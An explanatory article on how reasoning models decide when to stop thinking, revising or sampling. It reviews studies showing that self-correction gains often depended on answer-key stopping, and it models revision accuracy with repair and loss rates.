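# Deciding when to stop reasoning, with and without a verifier

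## What does a reasoning system need to know in order to stop?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain, revising its answer, or attempting the question many times. Each of these methods has to end with a single answer. A system uses a stopping rule to decide, at each point, whether to continue or to answer. This rule is easy to write when something outside the system confirms that an answer is correct, but most questions come without that confirmation.

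In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, a study of how to calibrate stopping rules, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave an arithmetic problem to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The task was to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At seven points, Dong and colleagues copied the unfinished reasoning, added the marker that normally ends a chain of thought and the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. Each completion is a provisional answer, the answer the model gives when its reasoning is interrupted at that point. The original chain continued unaffected.

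| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Anyone with the answer key can see that the model should stop at 512 tokens, because the second half of the chain only confirms the answer it already has. Without the key, only the sequence of provisional answers is available, and 99 is a plausible one. It is Allen's present age, a correct intermediate result but not what the question asks for, and it appears twice in a row. A rule that stops when two consecutive provisional answers agree would return 99 after 128 tokens. A rule that requires three would return 109, but only at 1,024 tokens. Counting the tokens used to request provisional answers, that saves only eight or nine tokens out of 1,065 compared with letting the model finish. If the question had asked for Allen's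 present age, stopping at the second 99 would have been right, so agreement between answers cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Three processes that have to end

The ages example is a single chain of thought. By default, such a chain ends when the model generates an end-of-thinking token, which *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes as the usual way reasoning models decide to stop. The model predicts this token in the same way as every other token, so its appearance doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, forced their model to answer early by appending the token, and forced it to continue by suppressing the token and writing "Wait" in its place. In their illustration, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two, and is about to stop reasoning. With "Wait" inserted, it rereads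 the question, counts again and gets three. The default stop would have been too early here, whereas in the ages example it came some 500 tokens later than necessary.

Operators usually cap the number of tokens because some chains run very long. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, up to 7.7% of chains, depending on the model and task, reached the cap before the model ended them. Current commercial systems still leave most of the decision to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether to think and how much, and users can raise or lower the amount with an effort setting.

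Models revise their answers in rounds. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used a typical arrangement in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers the question again with the review attached, with a separate prompt for each step. Each round of revision therefore takes two more calls to the model, and they allowed at most two rounds. In self-correction without feedback, which many papers call intrinsic self-correction, the model has no outside information about whether its answer is right. Other systems check the answer between rounds and send it back for repair if it fails. According to Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, these systems usually decide when to stop with a simple heuristic, such as a fixed number of rounds, a count of consecutive passes or a threshold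 on a score.

In repeated sampling, the model starts each attempt afresh, without access to the others. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. On a benchmark of real software faults, they stopped at 250 to limit the expense, because each attempt is a long exchange between the model and a code repository. Someone picks the limit beforehand, and when it is reached, the system still has to choose one attempt to return.

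Revision, chain of thought and sampling can each lose a correct answer in a different way as work continues. A round of revision can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A chain of thought keeps the earlier conclusion in the text, but the final answer may differ from it. With sampling, a correct attempt from draw 3 is still in the pool at draw 10,000, but there are many more attempts to choose from, and a wrong one may be chosen.

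One description of a stopping rule still fits all of them. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for ending a single chain early, divides such a method into four parts: the points at which it takes a measurement, the quantity it measures (such as a confidence score or agreement among provisional answers), the criterion that turns the measurement into a decision, and the intervention that makes the model answer. The natural point to measure is the end of a round for revision and the end of an attempt for sampling. Choosing when to measure and how to intervene is mostly engineering. The measurement itself is the difficult part, because it has to substitute for a fact that the system does not have.

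### Oracles and verifiers

An oracle is a perfectly reliable check on whether an answer is correct. In experiments it is nearly always a test's answer key, such as the 109 in the ages problem. Researchers can use the key to stop a process at the first correct answer, or to pick out the best step afterwards, to measure how well a perfect stopping rule could do. Such a system could not be used in practice because it needs the correct answer in advance, and Huang and colleagues remark that there is little reason to ask a model a question whose answer is already known.

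Sometimes correct labels are available but slow to obtain. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) studies searches in which a fast check screens every proposal, while the correct labels exist only for past runs. In its protein-design test, the fast check is a structure predictor, ESMFold. A slower predictor, AlphaFold 3, serves as the oracle that supplies the correct labels, but only because the benchmark defines a correct design by AlphaFold 3's output.

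A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, and it may err. The strictest kind is a proof checker, which accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step follows from what came before. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A sound verifier can still reject correct answers, and a proof checker rejects some arguments that a mathematician would find convincing, for instance because they leave out a step.

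Unit tests are weaker because they only compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs. For example, a sorting program that drops repeated entries passes every test in which the list has no repeats. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer like this, it is called a false acceptance, and a finite set of tests can always allow one. A model used as a judge can accept wrong answers and also reject right ones. Wu and colleagues have such a judge assess the same plan several times and count the votes, treating each vote as noisy evidence of whether the plan is valid, which they can't observe directly.

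A false acceptance ends the process with a wrong answer, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. A false rejection makes the process continue. In repeated sampling this wastes an attempt, which is tolerable, but in revision it risks turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Wu and colleagues describe how one error can lead to the other when the verifier rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the verifier then accepts the broken version.

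### Producing a correct answer and recognising it

Verifiers matter this much because models produce correct answers far more often than they can identify them. Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from precision, the ability to identify the correct attempts. On competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem without the answer key, using either a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers). The largest gain in accuracy with either method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the gap between coverage and accuracy grew from about 42 points to 57.

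*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this distance the generation-verification gap and defines it as the share of problems with a correct answer among the attempts minus the share for which the system returns one. With an oracle, the gap is zero by definition. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured it using 256 logged attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The attempts included a correct answer for 88% of the problems, and the most common answer was correct for 45%. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, so voting helped considerably, but nearly all of the gain came within about the first 64 attempts. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the exact percentages should not be applied to stronger ones, but the distinction between generating a correct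 answer and selecting it does not depend on them.

This happens even in the ages example. The model had produced the answer 109 within 512 tokens, but a vote over its provisional answers up to that point would have returned 99, which had come up twice. The vote would have been tied at 768 tokens, and 109 would have taken the lead only at 1,024.

Where an automatic check exists, a system that can produce a correct answer can also identify it. On the software faults, Brown and colleagues used a different model and checked its repairs with the repository's own unit tests, raising the share of problems solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Those tests also define "solved" on that benchmark, so a faulty repair that passes them counts as a success. Bay and Yearick consider perfect verifiers of any generality rare. Outside a few domains such as code, formal proof and questions with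 an answer key, a system has to choose an answer without an automatic check.

### Stopping now against going on

Every stopping decision rests on one comparison, which *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) formalizes for chains of thought. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that the provisional answer at a given point is correct. Continue accuracy is the probability, judged at that same point, that the final answer will be correct if the reasoning goes on. Continuing is worthwhile when continue accuracy exceeds stop-now accuracy by enough to justify the extra tokens. Someone has to decide how much accuracy a thousand tokens is worth, and that depends on who is paying for them and what a mistake would do.

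If an oracle reports that the current answer is correct, stop-now accuracy is 1 and continuing can't improve it. If it reports that the answer is wrong, stop-now accuracy is 0, and continuing uses tokens but can't reduce accuracy. In the ages problem, the provisional answer at 256 tokens, 112, is wrong, so continuing can only help. The answer is right by 512 tokens, and going on from there would waste 548 tokens or replace it with a wrong one. Without an oracle, a system has to estimate both how likely its answer is to be right and how more reasoning would change that likelihood. Low confidence alone is a poor reason to continue. A model that half remembers a date and gives it a 60% chance of being right may be just as unsure after another thousand tokens.

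Without an outside signal, further reasoning is not guaranteed to improve the answer, because a step that can correct a wrong answer can also spoil a right one, and nothing in the process ensures that corrections outnumber losses. An oracle provides this guarantee because the process stops at the first correct answer, so no later step can spoil it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) finds that, for revision with an oracle, accuracy climbs toward 100% as rounds are added, assuming each round corrects a fixed share of the wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues find in their experiments that correctness can fall as reasoning gets longer, although they note that several methods for shortening chains of thought assume it never does.

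Further reasoning can still improve an answer. The ages problem contains everything needed to reach 109, and the extra reasoning added only arithmetic and, it seems, a second look at what the question asked. The word "Wait" also gives no information about correctness, since Muennighoff and colleagues inserted it whether or not the model was right, but it raised their model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 50% to 57%. That examination has 30 problems, so the gain is two problems, and it had levelled off by the time they had blocked the model from stopping six times. Suppressing the end-of-thinking token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. More reasoning can also make answers worse. When Huang and colleagues had models from 2023 review and revise their own answers without feedback, accuracy mostly fell.

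## What happened to self-correction when the correct answers were withheld?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models mostly made their answers worse by reviewing them. Papers from earlier that year had reported clear gains with almost the same prompts and on some of the same tests. The results differed because the earlier experiments stopped revision as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key.

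### Stopping at the correct answer

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced a prompting method called Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). The model answers, reviews its answer and then revises it, which is the cycle Huang and colleagues later tested. In one RCI example, the model first gives a family's total income as $30,000, which is only the mother's income. When it reviews the answer, it notes that the total should include everyone and corrects the figure to $45,000.

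Kim and colleagues tested RCI with GPT-3.5 on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions, and it raised accuracy on all of them. Accuracy went from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 48.81% to 61.81% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. In every experiment, the loop ran for at most two rounds and ended once the model's answer matched the correct one. Kim and colleagues disclosed this when describing the method. They also reported that when the loop couldn't check against the correct answer, RCI only matched the accuracy of the model's first answers on half of the tests and did worse on the rest, because the model tended to find fault with correct answers.

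RCI was designed mainly to operate a computer, and for that task it had a check that needs no answer key and so is also available in use. If the model proposed a badly formed action, it revised the action up to three times, until the program that performs the clicks and keystrokes could execute it. This check doesn't catch actions that are executable but wrong.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of failures. An evaluator marks each attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the model's answer with the reference answer, and the model could retry a question until it had failed three times in a row. On 100 of these questions, with the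 relevant passages supplied, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%.

Shinn and colleagues describe this as correction "without access to the ground truth answer". The model never saw the reference answer, but after every attempt the evaluator marked its answer right or wrong, which is the information most needed for deciding when to stop. Their experiment had a control that the RCI experiments lacked. When the model retried its failed questions without writing notes, it solved none of them, so the notes contributed something beyond the extra attempts. But the notes could only help because the evaluator had already identified which questions needed another attempt.

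For programming, Reflexion checked each attempt with up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself, so the stopping rule didn't use the correct answers. GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The quality of the tests explains most of the difference. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The first attempts were right 60% of the time, the full method reached 68%, and reflection without tests fell to 52%. Without tests, the model had no signal to stop, so it edited in every round and damaged programs that already worked. Each of these differences is only four problems, but the direction agrees with what Kim and colleagues had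 seen.

### What a guesser gains from an answer key

Someone who guesses at random on a five-option question has a 20% chance of being right. If someone with the answer key tells them when a guess is wrong, they can rule out that option and guess again. Their chance of finding the right answer rises to 60% within three guesses and 100% within five, even though they still know nothing about the subject.

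Huang and colleagues built a random-guessing baseline for CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions. They kept GPT-3.5's first answers, 75.8% of which were right, and in each round replaced every wrong answer with a random pick from the options not yet tried. On average, this corrects a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, which raises accuracy to 87.9%. After four rounds it is 100%. When GPT-3.5 revised its own answers, and the answer key was used to stop it once an answer was right, it reached 89.7% in two rounds, less than two points above random guessing. GPT-4 did worse than random guessing. Its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, while random picks from the same starting point would have reached 91.0%. Presumably GPT-4 often repeated a wrong answer, which the baseline never does.

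StrategyQA, where RCI had its largest gain, is even easier to guess. Its questions have yes-or-no answers and the loop continues only when an answer is wrong, so a program that switched its answer whenever the loop continued would score 100% after one round. GPT-3.5 reached 61.81% with two rounds.

Guessing would take far longer to succeed on word problems with numerical answers, which have no short list of options to work through, but the same kind of bias remains. With oracle stopping, accuracy can't fall however bad the revisions are, so the result measures coverage over a few rounds. Coverage can rise even if the model can't identify which of its answers are correct.

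### The same prompts without the key

To measure how much revision helped in practice, Huang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments first with the answer key and then without it. They used all 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA and the same 100 HotpotQA questions as Shinn and colleagues, but without giving the model access to Wikipedia. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. Without the key, the model stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

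| Percentage correct | First answer | Oracle stopping, up to two rounds | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

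Without the correct answers, every gain in the oracle column disappears. After two rounds of self-correction, both models score lower on all three tests than they did with their first answers. GPT-3.5's differences on HotpotQA amount to a single question and mean little. GPT-4 gets 13 fewer of the 200 GSM8K questions right.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one. One problem was to calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days, at two yogurts a day and four yogurts for $5. The model correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with this answer, it responded that it had made a mistake in the daily cost and changed the answer to $37.50.

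GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 38.1%, is the most quoted of these results and probably the least general. The wrong options in that test tend to be loosely related to the question, so an instruction to "find problems with your answer" pushes the model toward one of them even when its answer is right. GPT-4 lost only 2.5 points in the same round with the same prompt. The version of GPT-3.5 also mattered. Huang and colleagues used the June 2023 release because the March release almost always judged its first answer correct, and so would have lost or gained very little from revision.

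Huang and colleagues tried several other self-correction prompts on GSM8K, and none raised accuracy. They also argue that a longer search would defeat the purpose, because finding a prompt that helps on a particular test means scoring candidates against that test's answers, so the choice of prompt would depend on the answer key. The same effort could instead go into improving the first prompt, which requires no extra calls to the model.

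They explain the losses by arguing that a good first prompt already draws out the best answer the model can give with that prompt. A request for review adds no information about the question, so it can only move the model away from that answer. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a model that has done too little work on a problem might use the second pass to do more, as happened when Muennighoff and colleagues inserted "Wait". But the explanation does fit the short questions in these tests, where GPT-4 already had 95.5% of the word problems right.

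Some gains from revision came from an unfair comparison, even where no answer key was involved. Self-Refine, another method from 2023, was tested on writing text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that every concept was required, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. Revision therefore appeared to help because it came with clearer instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first answers covered more concepts than Self-Refine's revised ones had, and revising them lowered the coverage.

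Debate among several copies of a model also takes more computation than a single attempt. Each copy answers the question, reads the others' answers and then revises its own. Three copies that each answer and revise once produce six answers, so debate should be compared with a majority vote over six independent attempts. Huang and colleagues found debate no better than voting when both used the same number of answers. Both methods benefit from having several answers to choose among, and the criticism in the debate added no measurable benefit beyond that.

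These findings don't apply to every kind of revision. Huang and colleagues accept that models can change the style of a text or make it less offensive when asked to review it. They suggest that models are much better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than at finding errors in their own reasoning.

### The same mistake in images

Image grounding means drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to do this in steps. The model predicts a box, sees it drawn on the image in red, and corrects it, twice in all. They trained it first on examples of corrections and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on how well the last box fitted.

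They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. On 505 test images, the original model got 79.6% right with a single box and no iteration. The trained model got 82.0%, but that score used, for each image, whichever of its three boxes best fitted the true one. No user could make that choice without already knowing where the object was. An earlier version of their paper reported the 82.0% as a success.

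Tripathy and Krishnan then rescored the same boxes with rules that a user could apply without the correct answers. Taking the first box gave 79.6% after the first stage of training and 79.4% after the second. Taking the last box gave 64.0% and 73.9%. Stopping once the box barely moved gave 68.5% and 75.6%, and no other rule based on the boxes' positions did better. The best label-free policy was therefore not to iterate. Reinforcement learning made iteration less harmful, mostly by teaching the model to leave its first box unchanged.

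A model that could identify which of its boxes was right would recover the missing gain. To test whether the model could do this, they drew each box on the image, asked the model whether the box was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". This probability had a correlation of only about 0.23 with how well the box fitted, and it averaged about 0.40 although most of the boxes were right. Choosing the box with the highest probability gave 72.3% after the first stage and 76.2% after the second, both lower than always using the first box. After the second stage, this rule agreed with the oracle's choice on 84.6% of the images. But the first box was already the best one in 90% of cases, so right choices gained almost nothing to offset the losses from wrong ones.

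Another test suggests that the problem went beyond poor judgment. Tripathy and Krishnan replaced the red box with the true one, so that the image showed the model the answer, and asked for one more correction. The average fit improved by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A misplaced box lowered the average fit by about 0.08 after the first stage and 0.06 after the second, although the model did not follow that box either. So the model reacted to the presence of a box but made little use of its position. A reliable verifier that gave its verdict by drawing on the image would apparently have helped this model little, but one that ended the loop at a good box would still have been useful.

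The experiment tested one small model with two corrections per image, and the disputed gain of 2.4 points amounts to about 12 images. Tripathy and Krishnan acknowledge that a separately trained checker might do better. They also propose that anyone who publishes results for an iterative method should report the accuracy of the first answer, the best accuracy under a list of label-free rules fixed in advance, and the accuracy with oracle selection. Iteration is worth the extra computation only if some label-free rule that iterates beats the first answer. Here the best such rule, choosing the box with the highest probability of "yes", fell short of the first answer by 7.3 points after the first stage of training and by 3.2 after the second.

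### Newer models deciding for themselves when to stop

The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments are now more than three years old and were not trained to check their work in a long chain of thought. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 later models, including many reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against the problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. A model had up to five turns and decided at each turn whether to revise further or stop, with no information about its grades.

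Revision changed very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score and went from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. The largest gain was 2.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model known for checking its work as it goes, lost 0.1 points, a negligible change on 1,000 problems. Several models without a long chain of thought lost between one and two points. Revision did much less damage than in 2023, but any benefit was also small, given that about 70% of even the best model's answers were wrong.

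The models' own stopping decisions were poor. On average they stopped between the third and fourth turns, when most of their answers were still failing. Models that continued longer tended to score lower, although this may only mean that weaker models revise more. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the model spends the first turn trying different approaches to a probability problem, and by the third turn it mostly confirms that its previous answer is consistent.

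The models did much better in another version of the test, in which Lee and colleagues told them after every turn which criteria they had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and most of the large models passed 90%, though GPT-5 reached only 79.0%. This guidance came from the mark scheme, so it gave the models more information than the oracle in the 2023 experiments, which only indicated whether the answer was right. When the models were told about only half of the criteria, they fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

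Lee and colleagues also gave the models the full checklist without saying which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in a single revision and reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can fix their answers but can't identify what needs fixing. That is plausible, but Huang and colleagues' point about prompts applies here too. The models saw the checklist only after their first answer, and a model that had seen it from the start would surely have written a better first answer. Knowing the criteria raised Gemini's score by about 40 points, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from revision.

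Even seeing the correct answer doesn't enable small models to correct themselves reliably. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a question it had got wrong, its own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that did not give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. This was under the most favourable stopping rule, because only wrong answers got a second attempt and no right answer could be lost. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of the long ones were repetitive or invented continuations of the problem.

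Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its error when shown the correct answer won't find the error without that answer. The setup doesn't quite test this, because the second attempt started from the question and the hint, without the earlier reasoning. A model might be bad at writing hints but still able to repair a faulty step it can see. Still, the result suggests that a perfect stopping signal would not be enough to make revision work well in models this small.

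### Tasks on which revision helps

There is also evidence that self-correction without feedback sometimes works. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its answers effectively on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. On the law problems in RefineBench, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, well above their average gains.

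In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of task on which self-correction helps. They gave five models one round of revision on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions (BBEH), expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and word games. Averaged over the models, accuracy or game score rose on every test. The table below shows some of the results, with the share of questions on which revision corrected a wrong answer and the share on which it made a right answer wrong.

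| Percentage of questions | First answer correct | Revised answer correct | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT), Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| BBEH, open answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2 | 43.4 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
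| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

Self-correction without feedback succeeded most clearly on the logic puzzles, where models spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers, against as much as 13.3% elsewhere. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy all of the conditions. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going down the list. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task are to check, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. The ratings are themselves the judgments of language models, but the pattern agrees with the earlier results, in which revision helped when the model could recognize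 a correct answer and leave it alone. A short program could also check the logic puzzles perfectly, so there is no need to do without a verifier on this task.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3.1 started with 13.5% of its answers correct and changed well over half of those, 8.5 points, to wrong ones. It still came out ahead because it had so many wrong answers to change. Random guessing scores 20% on questions with five options, so a model that starts at 13.5% on such questions could gain just by changing its answers, without identifying which were wrong.

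In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100% on the logic puzzles and gained 1 to 1.5 points on the two parts of BBEH. They suggest that strong models already do much of their checking before they answer, which leaves less for a revision to improve. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the newest model they tested, gained on every task, but it is a small model and started much lower. Neither is close to the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably gain even less on tests like these unless their training had made them markedly better at checking themselves.

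Each model revised exactly once, so no model had to decide when to stop. The experiments also compare a revised answer with a single first answer. Revision takes one or two more calls to the model, and a vote over two or three independent attempts might have gained as much on the harder questions. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 revised indiscriminately. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

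*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with voting. The model makes eight independent attempts at a problem, puts each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and returns the most common final answer. A bad revision then does less damage, because the other seven attempts may still give the correct answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a plain vote over eight attempts and 58.0% with revision before the vote. The gains were smaller for stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 79.0% to 81.6%, barely above the 81.0% it scored when a reward model picked one of the eight attempts.

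Bilal and colleagues hold the number of initial attempts equal, but not the amount of computation. Each round takes three calls to the model, so their method uses 104 calls per problem, against eight for the plain vote. They report the extra computation and say that they did not compare the two methods with equal amounts of it. Votes usually improve slowly after the first few dozen attempts, so a vote over 104 attempts might close some of the gap but seems unlikely to account for a doubling on MATH500. The criticism is not the main source of the gain, since Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% when they removed it and simply had the model rework its solution.

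The method stops after a fixed four rounds, and more rounds do not always improve accuracy. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight attempts scored 25.0% after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. Bilal and colleagues cite this comparison to support using four rounds, and they also include the 32.5% in their main results. Choosing the number of rounds this way relies on the answer key much less than stopping each question at its first correct answer, and the researchers did not choose the best setting for every model. But a user with a new kind of problem would need some questions with known answers to decide when to stop, and different ones to measure accuracy.

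## Why do revision, debate and voting level off below full accuracy?

A round of revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If both happen at steady rates, accuracy settles at the level where each round corrects as many answers as it spoils. Debate and voting level off for different reasons.

### Where repairs and losses balance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a round of revision with two probabilities. CL, the confidence level, is the chance that a right answer is still right after the round. CS, the critique score, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. The accuracy after the round is then the right answers that survive plus the wrong answers that the round repairs:

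next accuracy = CL × accuracy + CS × (1 − accuracy)

Take some illustrative numbers. A model has 80 of 100 questions right, with a CL of 0.95 and a CS of 0.10. It keeps 76 of its 80 right answers and repairs 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so it ends the round with 78. In the next round it has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to repair, so the decline slows. It stops at 66.7%, where the model loses 5% of 66.7 answers and repairs 10% of 33.3, about 3.3 each way. Setting the next accuracy equal to the present one gives the general formula:

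limit = CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS)

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. With the same two rates, a model that started at 40% would climb toward 66.7%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by CL − CS, which is 0.85 here, so most of the change in accuracy happens in the early rounds.

| Illustrative rates, starting from 80% | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
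|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL 0.95, CS 0.10 | 78.0% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| CL 0.95, CS 0.30 | 82.0% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| CL 1 (oracle), CS 0.10 | 82.0% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 100% |

Tripling the repair rate and adding an oracle have the same effect on accuracy in the first round. After that, accuracy soon levels off with the higher repair rate, but with the oracle it keeps rising even when the reviser is weak, because no right answers are lost.

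A round of revision raises accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils, which happens when accuracy starts below the limit. At 80% accuracy there are four right answers for every wrong one, so a wrong answer must be more than four times as likely to become right as a right answer is to become wrong. If 5% of right answers become wrong, more than 20% of wrong answers must become right (CS above 0.20). GPT-4 started at 95.5% on the word problems in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where the required ratio was about 21. Revision with the same correction and loss rates can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy but lower a strong model's.

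One round of revision is enough to estimate both rates, and the limits implied by Stav and colleagues' results vary widely. On the logic puzzles, Mistral Large kept 94% of its right answers and corrected half of its wrong ones, which implies a limit of about 89%, well above the 65.0% it reached after its single revision. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 kept 37% of its right answers and corrected 17% of its wrong ones. Its limit would be about 22%, so the rise from 13.5% to 20.0% was already most of the possible gain.

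### How well two rates describe real revision

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets covering word problems, programming and general knowledge. To get each revision, they asked the model the question again. They estimated CL and CS from one round, predicted the rest of the curve, and compared it with five measured rounds. The plotted curves match closely, but Yang and colleagues don't report the size of the error. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, including all eight datasets with GLM4-9B and all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

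In a more demanding test, they supplied Llama3-8B's first answers and varied the share that were right from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. Accuracy ended at the same level every time, so revision lowered it when every first answer was right. In another run they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, and Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round toward a limit below its first score.

The limit is specific to a model, prompt and task, and anything that changes the two rates moves it, as the gap between 22% and 89% suggests. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their theory "almost announces the death" of self-correction without feedback.

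The derivation also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, so every round works the same way. A model that can read the whole exchange might detect that it has been switching between two answers, or might become more likely to repeat one of them. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a chain of thought, where the model can see all its earlier reasoning.

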